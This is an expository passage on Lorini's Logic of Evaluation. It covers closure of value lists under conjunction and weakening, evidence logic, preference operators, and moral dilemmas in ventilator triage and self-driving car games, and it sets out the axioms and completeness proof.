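The inclusion criterion gives a new way to test the principles of conjunction, disjunction and weakening, which is to close the agent's list under one of them and check whether the order changes. Closing the list under conjunction or disjunction leaves the order unchanged.

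Adding the overlap X ∩ Y of two values X and Y to the list does not change the ranking of worlds. Suppose world v satisfies every value on the old list that world w satisfies. If w is in X ∩ Y, it is in both X and Y, so v is too. No new comparisons appear, because all the old values remain on the list. The ideal worlds also stay the same, because a world that belongs to every old value also belongs to every overlap.

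The argument for the union X ∪ Y is almost identical. If w is in X ∪ Y, it is in at least one of the two sets. World v is then in that set too, and so in the union. Adding the whole information set, as necessitation requires, is also harmless because every world satisfies it.

So whether Mary values inviting both Ann and Bob doesn't affect how she ranks the guest lists. It does affect which V-formulas are true and whether realism holds, because closing the triage agent's values under conjunction adds the empty set to them.

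Weakening is different. It adds every larger set within the information set, which turns the triage agent's two values into the six-entry list:

| World | Satisfied on the original list | Satisfied after weakening |
|---|---|---|
| w0 | None | {w0, w1}, {w0, w2}, {w0, w1, w2} |
| w1 | {w1} | {w1}, {w0, w1}, {w1, w2}, {w0, w1, w2} |
| w2 | {w2} | {w2}, {w0, w2}, {w1, w2}, {w0, w1, w2} |

World w0 now satisfies {w0, w2} but w1 does not, so w1 is no longer at least as good as w0. World w2 is no longer at least as good as w0 either, because w0 satisfies {w0, w1} and w2 does not. All three worlds are now incomparable, so the agent no longer ranks saving one patient above saving neither.

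The same thing happens in every model. After closure under weakening, w ⪯ v holds only if w = v or v is ideal:

1. Suppose that w and v are different worlds and that v is not ideal.
2. Then the original list contains some value X that v does not satisfy.
3. Add w to X. The result, X ∪ {w}, includes X, so weakening puts it on the list.
4. World w satisfies X ∪ {w}. World v does not, because v is not in X and is not w.
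5. So v fails to satisfy something that w satisfies, and w ⪯ v is false.

Conversely, every world is at least as good as itself, and an ideal world satisfies all the original values, so it also satisfies every set that includes one of them. The ideal worlds are therefore the same before and after.

The proof requires the list to contain sets such as X ∪ {w}, but a principle stated in formulas supplies only the sets that some formula describes. In the ventilator case, every set of worlds has such a formula, because p and q distinguish the three worlds.

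Weakening would do little harm to an agent with two ventilators, which would still rank w3 above every other world and aim for it. But the agent could no longer rank w0, w1 and w2 against one another, and in a dilemma, where no world is ideal, those are the only comparisons it has. This structural reason to reject weakening does not depend on intuitions about schools and masks.

### Whose values, and relative to what knowledge?

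V has the subscript i because values can differ between agents. Lorini considers this compatible with moral objectivism, the view that all agents start from the same ultimate principles. In his example, Ann and Bob both accept that unfair acts are deplorable. Ann, a utilitarian, thinks an act is fair if and only if it aims to maximise everyone's combined utility. Bob follows John Rawls and thinks an act is fair if and only if it aims to maximise the utility of the most disadvantaged person. Their values about how to put fairness into practice therefore differ, and Lorini attributes the difference to their epistemic states.

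Suppose a health budget can fund one of two plans for two districts. Plan T brings a benefit of 9 to one district and 1 to the other, and plan R brings 4 to each. T has the larger total (10 against 8), while R is better for the worse-off district (4 against 1). If Ann's only value is the set of worlds with plan T and Bob's is the set with plan R, the inclusion criterion gives them opposite rankings of the same two worlds.

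Deriving these lists from the shared principle is harder than the example suggests. Let f mean that the chosen plan is fair, u that it maximises the total, and r that it does best by the worse-off district. Suppose that both agents value f, that Ann knows f ↔ u, and that Bob knows f ↔ r. Then Ann values u and Bob values r, as Lorini intends. But whatever an agent knows is true, so f ↔ u and f ↔ r both hold at the actual world, and so does u ↔ r. The chosen plan must then be best by both standards or by neither, which rules out both T and R. So in the cases where Ann and Bob would disagree, at least one of them does not *know* what fairness requires. A modeller can either give them different lists directly, without deriving them from the shared principle, or replace knowledge with belief, which can be false.

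Ordinary differences in information do not cause this problem. Suppose a second ventilator is broken, and the doctor knows this but a nurse does not. The doctor's information set is {w0, w1, w2}, and the nurse's also contains w3. Both value saving A and saving B. The doctor's set contains no ideal world, and the doctor faces a dilemma. The nurse's set contains an ideal world, w3, so as far as the nurse knows, there may be no dilemma.

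### Evidence in place of values

Lorini notes that evidence logic computes an order from a neighbourhood function in a similar way. In van Benthem and Pacuit (2011), *Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief*, the sets on an agent's list are pieces of evidence about which world is actual. A piece of evidence may be misleading, meaning that its set excludes the actual world, and pieces from different sources may conflict. The only requirements are that the set of all worlds always counts as evidence and that the empty set never does. The second requirement is the counterpart of value realism.

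Suppose one test indicates that a patient has bacterial pneumonia (v1), another indicates viral pneumonia (v2), and neither points to a third possibility, a blood clot in the lung (v0). The evidence sets are {v1}, {v2} and {v0, v1, v2}. A world is at least as plausible as another if it belongs to every evidence set that contains the other. So v1 and v2 are each more plausible than v0 and incomparable with each other, as in the ventilator case. *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit, 2013) calls this ordering the specialization preorder, a construction borrowed from topology.

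van Benthem and Pacuit also prove a parallel to the result about conjunction. If one computes the order from the evidence and then recovers evidence sets from the order, one gets the original sets together with their non-empty overlaps, and adding these does not change the order.

A test that points to bacterial pneumonia is surely evidence for pneumonia, so weakening seems right for evidence, though not for values. Yet they do not close the evidence sets under weakening. They call it "a property of propositions supported by evidence, not of the evidence itself" and build it into the operator. The agent has evidence for φ if some evidence set lies inside the truth set of φ, even if the truth set is not itself an evidence set.

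Closing the sets would do damage here too. In evidence logic, the agent combines as many pieces of evidence as it consistently can, in every possible way, and believes whatever all these combinations support. In the example, it believes that the patient has pneumonia. If we add every larger set to the evidence, then {v0, v1}, {v0, v2} and {v0, v1, v2} form a new combination that the agent cannot extend any further, and the only world they share is v0. The agent stops believing that the patient has pneumonia, although it has received no new test result. (van Benthem and Pacuit remark that adding larger sets changes no formula of their basic language. This holds for "has evidence for", but the example is an exception for belief.)

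The same device would work for values. One could add a second operator to the Logic of Evaluation, meaning "some value of agent i requires φ". This would be true if one of the agent's values lies inside the truth set of φ. In Mary's case, the new operator would apply to opening the schools even though V does not. This would give defenders of weakening most of what they want without changing the ranking, because the list of values would not grow.

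In van Benthem and colleagues' more general models, the order is a separate component that only has to respect the evidence, meaning that if a world belongs to an evidence set, so does every world at least as plausible. This is one half of C4, which also requires the evidence to account for every missing comparison. Van Benthem and colleagues prove that each general model is the image of a model whose order does come from the evidence, under a map that preserves the truth of every formula, though the evidence-based model may be much larger.

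The analogy between evidence and values does not extend to how conflicts are resolved. If two pieces of evidence conflict, at least one is misleading, and another test may show which. The doctor's two values conflict even though neither is mistaken, and learning more helps only if it reveals a way to satisfy both.

### Preference without values

Naumov and Ovchinnikova (2023), in *An epistemic logic of preferences*, connect preference to knowledge but leave out values. Their models contain information sets and a strict ranking of worlds, which the modeller supplies. The agent prefers φ to ψ, written φ ▷ ψ, if every φ-world in its information set is strictly better than every ψ-world in it.

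In one example, Alex is going to buy one kind of fruit. From best to worst, he ranks cantaloupe on sale, apples on sale, bananas on sale, apples at the regular price, bananas at the regular price, and cantaloupe at the regular price. Before entering the shop, he knows none of the prices and has no preference between any two fruits. When he sees that cantaloupe is at the regular price, he prefers both apples and bananas to it. When he then learns that apples are on sale, he prefers apples to bananas, whether or not bananas are on sale.

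The restriction to information sets replaces von Wright's condition that all else be equal. Naumov and Ovchinnikova object that if "all else" includes what Alex's receipt shows, the condition requires comparing buying a cantaloupe honestly with buying apples and tricking the till into charging for a cantaloupe. They propose holding fixed only what the agent knows. Lorini's C1 has a similar effect, but it applies to the ranking of worlds rather than to a comparison between sentences.

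The operator ▷ cannot be defined using only knowledge and betterness operators. To prove this, Naumov and Ovchinnikova construct two models, each with four worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. In both, p is true at w2 and w4 and false at w1 and w3. In the first model, w2 and w4 are each better than both w1 and w3. In the second, w2 is better only than w1, and w4 is better only than w3. The agent prefers p to ¬p only in the first model, but every formula built from knowledge and strict betterness has the same truth value in both. From a given world, a betterness operator reaches only the better worlds, so it cannot distinguish a worse world from an incomparable one. If the ranking is total, no two different worlds are incomparable, and ▷ becomes definable.

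The two approaches are compatible because ▷ only has to be a strict partial order, and the strict part of an order computed from values is one.

Learning affects the two levels differently. Suppose that an agent's values are a fixed list of factual sentences, with no mention of what anyone knows. New information can then remove worlds from the ranking, but it cannot reorder those that remain, because each remaining world still makes the same sentences true. Preferences between sentences are less stable, and Naumov and Ovchinnikova give a case in which one reverses. An agent who has tossed a coin, and who fears that the world will end tomorrow, considers two sentences:

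- φ: the agent knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the world ends tomorrow.
- ψ: the agent knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the world does not end tomorrow.

Before seeing the coin, the agent does not know that it landed heads, so φ is true only in worlds that survive, and the agent prefers φ to ψ. If the agent then learns that the coin landed heads, φ is true only in worlds that end, and the agent prefers ψ to φ, even though its ranking of the worlds has not changed.

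Under the definition of ▷, an agent also has preferences about things it knows to be impossible. If no world in the information set makes ψ true, then every φ-world is trivially better than every ψ-world. Naumov and Ovchinnikova acknowledge a controversial instance, in which someone who learns that they have a terminal disease thereby prefers dying to staying alive. The triage agent knows that it cannot save both patients, so it trivially prefers saving neither to saving both, and also saving both to saving neither. The inclusion criterion does not produce such preferences because it compares only worlds in the information set, which in the ventilator case contains no world where both patients live.

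## How is a dilemma expressed, and does the logic resolve it?

In the Logic of Evaluation, agent i faces a dilemma between φ and ψ when this formula is true:

Vᵢφ ∧ Vᵢψ ∧ Kᵢ¬(φ ∧ ψ)

An agent is in a dilemma when it values φ, values ψ, and knows that it will not get both. The ventilator case is an example, with p for φ and q for ψ. The formula has the same form as the one Vaz Silva and Skurt use for obligations, but with knowledge in place of impossibility. So an agent that doesn't know its values conflict is not in a dilemma by this definition.

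An agent in a dilemma knows that its situation is not ideal. This follows from two of Lorini's axioms, Vᵢφ → KᵢVᵢφ (the agent knows what it values) and (Vᵢφ ∧ idᵢ) → φ (an ideal world satisfies every value):

1. By the first axiom, Vᵢφ and Vᵢψ give KᵢVᵢφ and KᵢVᵢψ.
2. The agent knows every theorem, including the second axiom, so Kᵢ(idᵢ → φ) and Kᵢ(idᵢ → ψ).
3. Together these give Kᵢ(idᵢ → (φ ∧ ψ)).
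4. Since Kᵢ¬(φ ∧ ψ), it follows that Kᵢ¬idᵢ.

Let K̂ᵢφ abbreviate ¬Kᵢ¬φ, which means that φ is true at some world in the information set. The axiom for value consistency is K̂ᵢidᵢ, which is the negation of line 4. With this axiom, a dilemma is a contradiction, so a modeller who wants to describe a dilemma must leave the axiom out.

The converse of the derivation fails. In the case of the urgent call and the school play, any two of the three values are compatible but there is no ideal world, so that dilemma needs a longer formula. A single unachievable value, such as the pacifist's, also rules out an ideal world, and it makes the formula too easy to satisfy. The pacifist knows that peace will not occur together with anything else, and so is in a "dilemma" between peace and every other value. Value realism removes cases like the pacifist's, because it implies K̂ᵢφ for every φ that the agent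 values.

### What the agent can rationally choose

Lorini calls a world in the information set a best alternative if no world in the set is better than it. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, call such a world maximal, and contrast it with an optimal world, which is at least as good as all the others. The two notions differ only when some worlds are incomparable. In the ventilator case, w1 and w2 are both maximal and neither is optimal. In logics where something is obligatory if it is true at all the best worlds, taking "best" to mean optimal would leave the triage agent with no best world, and everything would be obligatory again.

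A candidate choice is a class of best alternatives that are equally good. The triage agent has two, {w1} and {w2}. If the model also recorded which nurse fits the ventilator, each would contain several worlds, because none of the agent's values concerns the nurse. Lorini then defines "agent i can rationally choose that φ":

Cᵢφ = K̂ᵢ(φ ∧ [⪯ᵢ]φ)

There must be a world in the information set where φ is true and remains true at every world at least as good. (Every world is at least as good as itself, so [⪯ᵢ]φ already implies φ and the first conjunct is redundant.) For the triage agent this gives:

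| Formula | What the agent would choose | True? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cp | To save A | Yes | Only w1 is at least as good as w1 |
| Cq | To save B | Yes | Only w2 is at least as good as w2 |
| C¬p | Not to save A | Yes | p is false at w2 |
| C(¬p ∧ ¬q) | To save neither | No | w1 and w2 are better than w0 |
| C(p ∧ q) | To save both | No | p ∧ q is true at no world in the set |

The logic resolves part of the dilemma. The agent must not stand by while both patients die, and either rescue is rational. The model gives no basis for choosing between the two rescues, so a designer who wants a single answer has to add something, such as a priority among the values.

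The language can also express what all the candidate choices have in common, though Lorini does not define an operator for it. In a finite information set, K⟨⪯⟩[⪯]φ is true exactly when φ is true at every best alternative. This is because the formula requires that, for every world in the set, there is one at least as good where φ is true and remains true in all worlds at least as good as that one. The formula is true for p ∨ q but false for p and for q, so the agent may save either patient, but every rational choice saves someone.

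### Why two rational choices do not combine

C is not a normal operator. Cp is true because of w1, and C(p → (p ∧ q)) is true because of w2, where p is false and so the implication holds. If C distributed over implication, these would yield C(p ∧ q), and the agent could rationally choose to save both patients with one ventilator.

This cannot happen under value consistency, because some world in the information set is then ideal. By the inclusion criterion, an ideal world is at least as good as every other world in the set, and a world that is not ideal lacks some value and is strictly worse. The best alternatives are therefore the ideal worlds, which all satisfy the same values and form a single candidate choice. Cφ is then equivalent to K(id → φ), which means that φ is true at all ideal worlds in the information set, so C is a normal modal operator.

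C distributes whenever an agent has only one candidate choice, even if the agent has no ideal world. For example, a pacifist who also values helping a neighbour, and can do so, has no ideal world, but C still distributes because the worlds where the neighbour gets help are the only candidate choice. Value consistency is the condition that guarantees distribution for every agent in every model.

Parent and Benzmüller study a rule for conditional obligation from the philosopher David Lewis. The rule is the same test as C when it has no condition and is applied within one information set. They encoded the rule in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks and finds proofs, and confirmed that distribution holds if the betterness order is transitive and total. The triage agent's order is transitive but not total. The program also found a two-world model in which something and its opposite are both obligatory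 under Lewis's rule, but not everything is obligatory.

Allowing choices to be combined only where the combination is possible would not work for C. Beirlaen proposes a restriction of this kind for "ought", making the combination of two oughts conditional on the principle that ought implies can. But the triage agent can rationally choose not to save A, and can rationally choose not to save B. It could also save neither, by hesitating, so the restriction would still let the two choices be combined. The result would be w0, the outcome that the logic was supposed to exclude.

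### When outcomes improve without end

According to Lorini's Proposition 4.3, Cφ is true if and only if φ is true throughout at least one candidate choice. The right-to-left direction always holds, because anything at least as good as a best alternative is equally good and so belongs to the same candidate choice, where φ is true.

The left-to-right direction can fail. Suppose an agent can order any whole number of vaccine doses, without limit, and for each number k it values the delivery of at least k doses. In world n, exactly n doses arrive, which satisfies values 0 to n. World n + 1 satisfies all of those and one more, so it is strictly better. There are therefore no best alternatives and no candidate choices. But "at least five doses arrive" is true at world 5 and at every better world, so C is true of it. The same holds for every k, so the agent "can rationally choose" at least k doses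 for every k, even though there is no particular number that it can rationally choose.

This agent also knows that no world is ideal, although any finite number of its values can be satisfied together. No formula of the kind at the start of this section describes this conflict, however many values it lists.

The proposition holds if every world in the information set is either a best alternative or strictly worse than one. Parent and Benzmüller call the general form of this condition smoothness. Suppose φ is true at v and at every world at least as good as v. The condition guarantees that some best alternative u is at least as good as v. Every world at least as good as u is also at least as good as v, so φ is true throughout u's candidate choice.

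Requiring that some best alternative exist is not enough. If we add to the vaccine model one world where the agent spends the money on a clinic instead, satisfying a separate value and none of the others, that world is incomparable with the rest and is therefore a best alternative. C is still true of "at least five doses arrive", even though that statement is false in the only candidate choice.

In practice the repair is not very restrictive. A strict improvement always satisfies at least one additional value, so an agent with a finite list of values cannot go on improving forever. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) ranks worlds by inclusion of the obligations they violate, and also gets smoothness from a finite set of obligations. Value consistency is sufficient as well, since an ideal world is at least as good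 as all the others.

### Two robots and a charger

Lorini's own example of rational choice has no dilemma in it. Two mobile robots collect objects in a room where an obstacle blocks the battery charger. Each can remove the obstacle or leave the work to the other. For robot 1, let r₁ mean that it removes the obstacle, c₁ that it charges its battery, and e₁ that it is exploited, and likewise for robot 2. Let f mean that the way to the charger is free. There are four hypotheses:

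- φ1: each robot values charging its own battery and not exploiting the other.
- φ2: each robot knows that a world where it charges without exploiting the other is ideal for it.
- φ3: each robot knows that charging requires f, and that f requires r₁ or r₂.
- φ4: each robot knows that if one of them removes the obstacle alone, that one is exploited.

It follows that if the robots' values are consistent, each robot can rationally choose to remove the obstacle and cannot rationally choose not to (Cᵢrᵢ ∧ ¬Cᵢ¬rᵢ).

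The printed formula for φ1 is V₁c₁ ∧ V₂c₂ ∧ V₁¬e₂ ∧ V₁¬e₁. The last conjunct gives robot 1 the value of not being exploited, but the description calls for V₂¬e₁, robot 2's value of not exploiting robot 1. Because of this slip, the printed hypotheses do not entail C₂r₂. Suppose both robots in fact remove the obstacle and charge. Robot 1 knows this, but robot 2 cannot rule out that robot 1 did the work alone. If robot 2 values only a charged battery, both possibilities are ideal for it. All the printed hypotheses are then true, but C₂r₂ is false.

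With the correction, the argument for robot 1 is short:

1. By value consistency, robot 1's information set contains a world that is ideal for it. Take any such world.
2. By φ1, c₁ is true there and e₂ is false.
3. By φ3, c₁ requires f, and f requires r₁ or r₂.
4. If r₁ were false, robot 2 would have removed the obstacle alone, and by φ4 e₂ would be true. So r₁ is true.
5. Every world at least as good as an ideal world is ideal, so r₁ is true at all of them, and C₁r₁ follows.
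6. For C₁¬r₁ to be true, r₁ would have to be false at some world and at every world at least as good. The ideal worlds are among these, and r₁ is true there. So C₁¬r₁ is false.

Exchanging the robots gives the same result for robot 2. If the robots know the hypotheses, they also know this conclusion about each other.

The proof does not use φ2, but it does need value consistency. Suppose robot 1 has a broken arm and knows it cannot move the obstacle. Either robot 2 clears the way alone and both robots charge, or nobody clears it and neither charges. Robot 1 then has to exploit robot 2 or run down its battery. All four hypotheses are still true, but r₁ is false in both worlds, so C₁¬r₁ is true and C₁r₁ is false.

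The proof can use φ2 if value consistency is replaced with the seemingly weaker assumption that each robot considers it possible to charge without exploiting the other. By φ2, a world where it does so is ideal, so each robot considers an ideal world possible, and the proof works as before. This version seems preferable because a designer can more easily check whether a robot is able to charge without exploiting the other than whether its values are consistent in general.

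### Is this a genuine moral dilemma?

Philosophers disagree about whether genuine moral dilemmas exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, in a genuine dilemma the agent is morally required to do each of two actions and can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers whether to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has lost his mind. Most people think that protecting others plainly comes first, so this is a conflict of values but not a genuine dilemma.

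Lorini's formula does not distinguish Plato's case from the ventilator case. If an agent values both returning what it has borrowed and protecting people, and each outcome satisfies only one of these values, the inclusion criterion makes the outcomes incomparable, so returning the weapon counts as a rational choice. This is surely wrong. Parent's logic avoids this problem for rules with exceptions, because an obligation does not count as violated when a more specific one overrides it. If one rule is to return borrowed things and another is to keep a weapon from an owner who has lost his mind, keeping the weapon from him violates neither rule.

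Ruth Barcan Marcus defended genuine dilemmas with a very similar case. As Greenspan (1983) describes it, a doctor ought to save each of two patients who are equally in need of attention, but cannot save both. Marcus holds that the moral code itself gives opposing recommendations here, so the doctor is not merely unsure which patient to save. She still considers the code consistent, because in some possible world everyone can obey all its rules. The triage agent's values are consistent in this sense, since both could be satisfied with a second ventilator. They fail Lorini's value consistency because the agent has ruled that possibility out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that Marcus's kind of consistency is no comfort to someone who has to act in this world.

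Bernard Williams also defended moral conflict, and in *Ethical consistency* he likened it more to conflicts of desires than to conflicts of beliefs. Finding out that two beliefs cannot both be true is a reason to give one up, but finding out that two desires cannot both be satisfied usually is not. The basic Logic of Evaluation fits his view, since both of the doctor's values stay on the list after she learns that they conflict. Williams and Marcus also appeal to the guilt that an agent appropriately feels afterwards, whichever option it took.

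Opponents such as Earl Conee hold that the deontic principles which turn dilemmas into contradictions are conceptual truths, so there can be no dilemmas. McConnell's *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978) argues that the usual reasons for believing in dilemmas are too weak to justify giving up such principles. When the two sides are equal, opponents usually take Brink's view that the agent is only required to do one or the other. If two people are drowning and you can save only one, few would say that you do wrong whichever you save. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) applies this to people in equal need, provided that none of them has a particular claim on one's help. A doctor's patients arguably do have such a claim, as swimmers do on a lifeguard, so the ventilator case is harder for opponents than the drowning case.

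The opponents could still be right about Lorini's model, because the formula Vp ∧ Vq ∧ K¬(p ∧ q) does not imply that the agent will do anything wrong. Conee and Marcus could both accept every formula that is true in the ventilator case. To get a conflict of all-things-considered duties, the model would need a further principle that leads from what an agent values to what it must do, and Conee and Marcus would disagree about that principle.

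The operator C leaves the same question open. Lorini reads Cφ as "can rationally choose", so Cp and Cq give the doctor two acceptable options, much as the opponents say. Van Fraassen used the same condition for "ought", and so does Parent when making no assumptions about what is normal. The doctor then ought to save each patient, as Marcus says. The two readings have the same models and truth conditions and differ only in the English word used for C. The fact that Cp and Cq can both be true even when p and q conflict is therefore no evidence that genuine dilemmas exist.

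### Dilemmas as forced choices in games

Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, define a dilemma by what an agent's actions guarantee. Their formula [C : X]ₛ concerns a coalition C, which may be a single agent, a finite set X of statements, and a function s that limits how much each agent will sacrifice. The formula is true if every strategy of the coalition guarantees some particular statement in X, whatever the others do within their limits, and no smaller non-empty subset of X has this property. The last condition keeps irrelevant statements out of X.

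The triage agent faces the dilemma [a : A dies, B dies]. Giving A the ventilator guarantees that B dies, giving it to B guarantees that A dies, and hesitating guarantees both. If the agent draws lots instead, this guarantees that one patient dies, but it guarantees neither A's death nor B's, so Naumov and Yew's dilemma disappears. Lorini's dilemma remains, because the agent still values both lives and still knows that it cannot save both.

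The definitions also differ in the role of knowledge. In an imperfect-information version of Naumov and Yew's games, an agent that does not know which of two levers kills Alice and which kills Bob faces no dilemma, because it cannot consciously choose either death. Under Lorini's formula, knowing that one of them will die is enough for a dilemma.

Naumov and Yew compare their dilemma operator with blameworthiness. An agent is blamable for an outcome if it happens and the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it. With or without the lottery, the agent is therefore blamable for the death of whichever patient dies, but not for the fact that someone dies. Naumov and Yew use two games with this structure to prove that blameworthiness cannot define the dilemma operator.

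Their definition contains no values. A person who must take either tea or coffee faces a "dilemma" in exactly the same sense, and a modeller has to choose statements that matter morally. What the definition has, and Lorini's logic lacks, is an explicit account of actions and of other agents. Naumov and Yew's main example needs both. Four pedestrians are stranded on a highway, and two self-driving cars, a and b, are too close to stop. Each can pull left, go straight, or pull right into a bus, which is bus c for car a and bus d for car b. The table lists whose occupants die, or the pedestrians:

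| | b pulls left | b goes straight | b pulls right |
|---|---|---|---|
| a pulls left | Pedestrians | a and b | b and d |
| a goes straight | a and b | Pedestrians | b and d |
| a pulls right | a and c | a and c | a, b, c and d |

Only some of the passengers in a bus die. If car a pulls right, deaths in both a and c are guaranteed. If it does anything else, the only guarantee is that the pedestrians die, or people in a and b die, or people in b and d die. Car a's dilemma is between these two statements.

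A limit on sacrifice removes actions whose cost exceeds it. Costs are adjusted so that the lowest is zero. For example, if a car's four options guarantee 5, 9, 5 and 7 deaths, their costs can be 0, 4, 0 and 2. Naumov and Yew apply this to a Mercedes-Benz manager's 2016 remark that the company's cars should "save the one in the car", a policy the company later retracted. If the cost counts guaranteed deaths inside the car and car a's limit is zero, pulling right is removed. This leaves car a with one statement, which is no longer a dilemma in the ordinary sense. Pulling left could kill its passengers, but the policy allows it because their deaths are not guaranteed.

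The limit settles car a's choice between the bus and the rest, which the inclusion criterion could not do if the car valued everyone's life. But it does so because someone has already decided whose deaths count against an action. The limit also changes car b's position, even though b has no limit of its own, because b no longer has to allow for car a hitting the bus.

If both cars follow the policy and decide together, the outcome depends on whether the limit applies to each car or to the pair. If it applies to each car, it doesn't rule out a head-on collision, because neither car's action alone guarantees one, so the cars face a dilemma between colliding and killing the pedestrians. A limit on their joint decision rules out the collision as well, and the pedestrians die.

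## Which inferences are valid, and what can the language not say?

Lorini's Logic of Evaluation (LEV) adds fourteen axioms and one rule to propositional logic. Together they prove every formula that is true in all evaluative models. But they would prove the same formulas if an agent's values only constrained its ranking rather than determining it, which limits what anyone can learn about an agent from the formulas true of it.

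### The axioms

Four axioms describe knowledge. The triage agent knows ¬(p ∧ q), so by distribution it also knows p → ¬q, which means that if it saves A, it does not save B. By axiom T, what it knows is true, so it will not save both, and by axiom 4, it knows that it knows this. The last axiom, φ → KK̂φ, means that if the agent saves A, it knows that saving A is possible. The necessitation rule lets us infer Kφ from any theorem φ.

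Three axioms describe betterness: distribution, T and 4. At w1, where the agent saves A, both [⪯]p and [⪯](p → ¬q) are true. By distribution, [⪯]¬q is also true, which means that no outcome at least as good as w1 saves B. By axiom T, p is true wherever [⪯]p is. By axiom 4, [⪯]p implies [⪯][⪯]p, so no series of improvements starting from w1 reaches an outcome where A is not saved.

The other seven axioms link these operators to values and ideal worlds:

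| Axiom | Plain reading | Use in the ventilator case |
|---|---|---|
| Kφ → [⪯]φ | The agent compares only outcomes it considers possible | It knows ¬(p ∧ q), so no outcome at least as good as the present one saves both patients |
| K(φ ↔ ψ) → (Vφ → Vψ) | If the agent knows that two sentences coincide, it values both or neither | It values saving B, so it values saving B and not A |
| Vφ → KVφ | The agent knows what it values | It values saving A at all three worlds, including those where A dies |
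| (Vφ ∧ φ) → [⪯]φ | No outcome that gives up a satisfied value is at least as good | Saving B is not at least as good as saving A |
| (Vφ ∧ id) → φ | An ideal world satisfies every value | Both patients would have to live in an ideal world |
| [⪯]φ → K(id → φ) | An ideal world is at least as good as every outcome the agent considers possible | [⪯]p is true at w1, so A lives in any ideal world |
| id → [⪯]id | Only ideal worlds are at least as good as an ideal world | With a second ventilator, no outcome in which a patient dies is at least as good as one in which both live |

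Two further axioms are optional: Kφ → ¬V¬φ for value realism and K̂id for value consistency.

The axioms also settle what an agent can rationally choose. Recall that Cφ abbreviates K̂(φ ∧ [⪯]φ). Suppose that an agent values φ and considers φ possible:

1. Since the agent knows what it values, Vφ gives KVφ.
2. The agent knows every theorem, including (Vφ ∧ φ) → [⪯]φ, so K(φ → [⪯]φ).
3. By K̂φ, some world in the information set makes φ true. By line 2, [⪯]φ is true there too, so Cφ holds.

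So (Vφ ∧ K̂φ) → Cφ is a theorem, which means an agent can rationally choose any value it considers achievable, whatever else it values. In Plato's case of the borrowed weapon, returning the weapon stays rational no matter what values are added, as long as the agent still values returning what it has borrowed and considers it possible. A designer who wants other values to override that one has to rewrite it or replace the inclusion criterion.

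### Why the completeness proof needs quasi-models

To prove completeness, Lorini shows that every consistent formula is true at some world of some model. The proof starts with a standard construction called the canonical model, whose worlds are consistent sets of formulas that contain, for every formula, either it or its negation. One world is at least as good as another if it contains φ whenever the other contains [⪯]φ, and the K-formulas determine the information sets in the same way. For each formula Vφ in a world, the agent's list of values there includes the set of worlds that contain φ and belong to the agent's information set.

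The order in this model therefore comes from the [⪯]-formulas and the values from the V-formulas. Only the axioms connect the two, and they guarantee four conditions:

- If v is at least as good as w, then v satisfies every value that w satisfies.
- An ideal world satisfies every value.
- An ideal world is at least as good as every world in its information set.
- Any world at least as good as an ideal world is ideal.

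Lorini calls a structure with these properties a quasi-model. It meets only half of the inclusion criterion, because v may satisfy every value that w satisfies without being at least as good as w. Similarly, a world may satisfy every value without being ideal.

A two-world example shows that a quasi-model need not be an evaluative model. Let a and b be worlds that an agent cannot tell apart, with p true at a and false at b. The agent has no values, neither world is ideal, and neither is at least as good as the other. All four conditions hold trivially, but this is not an evaluative model because both worlds satisfy the same values, namely none. They should therefore be equally good by the inclusion criterion, and both should be ideal.

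Lorini turns a quasi-model into an evaluative model by giving every world a twin at which the same basic sentences are true. The twins have the same ranking among themselves as the originals. An original and a twin are comparable only if at least one of them is ideal. For each world that is not ideal, Lorini then adds a new value, the set of all worlds at least as good as that world.

In the example, the worlds are now a, a′, b and b′, and the new values are {a}, {a′}, {b} and {b′}. Each world satisfies one value that no other world satisfies, so all four are incomparable and none is ideal. The inclusion criterion produces the ranking that the quasi-model had without any values.

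Every formula is true at both a world and its twin or at neither, so its truth set never contains one without the other. Each new value, such as {a}, contains some world without its twin, so it is not the truth set of any formula. The new values therefore make no new V-formula true, and every formula of the language keeps its truth value. Without the twins, adding {a} and {b} as values to the original two-world model would give the right ranking, but {a} is the truth set of p there, so the agent would now value p, which it did not before.

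Van Benthem and colleagues use many more copies to prove the corresponding result about evidence. In the simplest case, they make a copy of each world for every way of labelling all the worlds with 0 or 1. A three-world model then grows to 24 worlds, while Lorini's method would produce six.

### What no formula can express

The construction preserves every formula at once, so even an infinite set of formulas cannot express that an agent's ranking comes from its values alone. A set of formulas can be true of an agent whose ranking follows from its values by inclusion exactly when it can be true of an agent in a quasi-model. Adding the missing half of the inclusion criterion makes no further formula valid.

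The two-world example also shows that an agent can have values even when the language can express none of them. At a, ¬Vφ is true for every formula φ, but [⪯]p is also true. An agent with no values should be indifferent between a and b, which would make [⪯]p false at a because p is false at b. In the evaluative model with twins, the agent is not indifferent because it has four values that no formula describes.

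A twin is easiest to picture as an outcome that differs from the original in a way the language has no sentence for. For example, a and a′ might differ in which of two identical machines the unit uses. If the modeller added a sentence for that difference, the language could express the hidden values. But the larger language might still not cover other differences.

### Comparing sentences instead of worlds

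The ranking orders worlds, but people usually ask about options such as "treat" and "wait", each of which may have several outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the step from ranking worlds to ranking options the lifting problem. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem and colleagues) lists eight ways of comparing two sentences by comparing the worlds where they are true. Its formulas quantify over all the worlds in a model. Replacing these quantifiers with K and K̂ restricts the comparisons to the outcomes an agent considers possible. In the table, ⟨≺⟩φ means that φ is true at some strictly better world, and [≺]φ means that φ is true at every strictly better world.

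| Comparison | Formula | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Some φ-outcome is at least as good as some ψ-outcome | K̂(ψ ∧ ⟨⪯⟩φ) | None |
| For every ψ-outcome there is a φ-outcome at least as good | K(ψ → ⟨⪯⟩φ) | None |
| Some φ-outcome is strictly better than some ψ-outcome | K̂(ψ ∧ ⟨≺⟩φ) | Strict operator |
| For every ψ-outcome there is a strictly better φ-outcome | K(ψ → ⟨≺⟩φ) | Strict operator |
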